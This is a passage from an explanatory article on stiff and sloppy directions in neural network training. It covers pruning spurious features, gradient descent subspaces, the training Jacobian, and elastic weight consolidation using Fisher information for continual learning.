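Bernstein and colleagues found a similar improvement in a small transformer. Each input was a list of example pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule, and the transformer had to predict the last y. Early in training, it learned to work out new rules from the examples. With more training on a limited set of rules, it memorized those and became worse at new ones.

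In a three-block transformer, keeping only the stiffest directions of the second block's feed-forward component recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, but made the transformer worse at the rules it had memorized. The same edit to any other component made it worse at both new and memorized rules.

They explain how this can happen with a linear model that has r informative features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that have nothing to do with the correct answer. In a limited dataset, barcodes happen to correlate with errors in the labels, so the fitted model uses them to reproduce those errors. Deleting the barcode weights after fitting reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled data by

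V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where V is the total variance of the label errors and n is the number of training examples. With 10 informative features and 500 barcodes, the reduction is about 1.02V for 1,000 examples but only 0.005V for 100,000.

The formula assumes that the researcher can tell barcodes from informative features. If each barcode has a variance of 1, an informative feature stands out only when its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.7 with 1,000 examples. Weaker features mix with the barcodes, so removing sloppy directions also discards useful information. It is best to keep every direction when label errors are rare and an intermediate number when they are common.

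### Sloppy directions during training

Directions outside the stiffest few also matter while a network is learning. The gradient soon lies almost entirely along the top Hessian eigenvectors, so Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) that learning might happen mostly there. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) tested this by changing the updates partway through training. The loss stopped falling when only the part of each update along the top eigenvectors was kept, but training went on as well as before when that part was removed and only the small remainder was left.

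A loss of ½(1000x² + y²) shows why. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along x, but x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.55. The randomness of small batches keeps pushing x away from zero, and most of each update corrects the latest push. Progress comes from slow movement along y. Song and colleagues found that the gradient no longer lined up with the top eigenvectors when they used the whole dataset for every update.

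The stiff directions can still help keep training stable. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training without them from the start often diverges at larger learning rates.

The remainder in these experiments includes every direction beyond the first ten or so, and many of those are still fairly stiff. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, studied much flatter directions. They trained a network with 4,810 weights to recognise handwritten digits and calculated how a small change in the initial weights would affect the final ones. In about 3,000 directions, the change remained almost unaltered after training. Most of these directions hardly affect the network's predictions on digits, so their Fisher eigenvalues are tiny.

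Training only within these directions failed, while training only outside them worked about as well as usual. Moving the final weights along these directions barely changed the predictions for new digits, but it changed the predictions for images of white noise about as much as moving the weights in other directions did.

### Protecting what a network has learned

Researchers were using the Fisher matrix to decide which weights a network could safely change long before these experiments. A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually forgets the first, because the new training overwrites weights that the old task needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task B:

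L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for that task, and λ sets how strongly the weights are protected. Weights that mattered for the old task become hard to change, while the others can still change freely.

With this penalty, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and kept high accuracy on the earlier ones. Protecting every weight equally preserved performance on the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. The penalty also let a single network learn to play several games in a sequence of ten Atari games, whereas with ordinary training it never mastered more than one at a time. It still scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

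Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that their estimates of importance were partly to blame, so they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative. But noise in directions with a Fisher eigenvalue of zero, which should have had no effect, did as much harm as noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values. They concluded that they had been overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

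Using only the diagonal of the matrix causes a further problem, because it ignores how weights compensate for one another. In the two-exponential model, the quadratic approximation with the full matrix gives a divergence of 25 for a step of 0.1 in the stiff direction and 0.07 for a step of the same size in the sloppy direction. The diagonal entries alone give 13 and 12, so the penalty would be almost the same for both steps.

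Elastic weight consolidation remains a standard baseline, but van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that researchers compute the Fisher values in different ways and rarely describe how. Some popular software adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients from different images can cancel. In a test that split CIFAR-10 into five tasks, average accuracy was 69.5% without protection, 83.4% with this shortcut and 84.9% with exact diagonal values. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so protection clearly helps, but the exact calculation's advantage over the shortcut is uncertain. Exact values from only 500 images per task gave 84.6%, and van de Ven recommends saving time this way rather than using a cruder formula.
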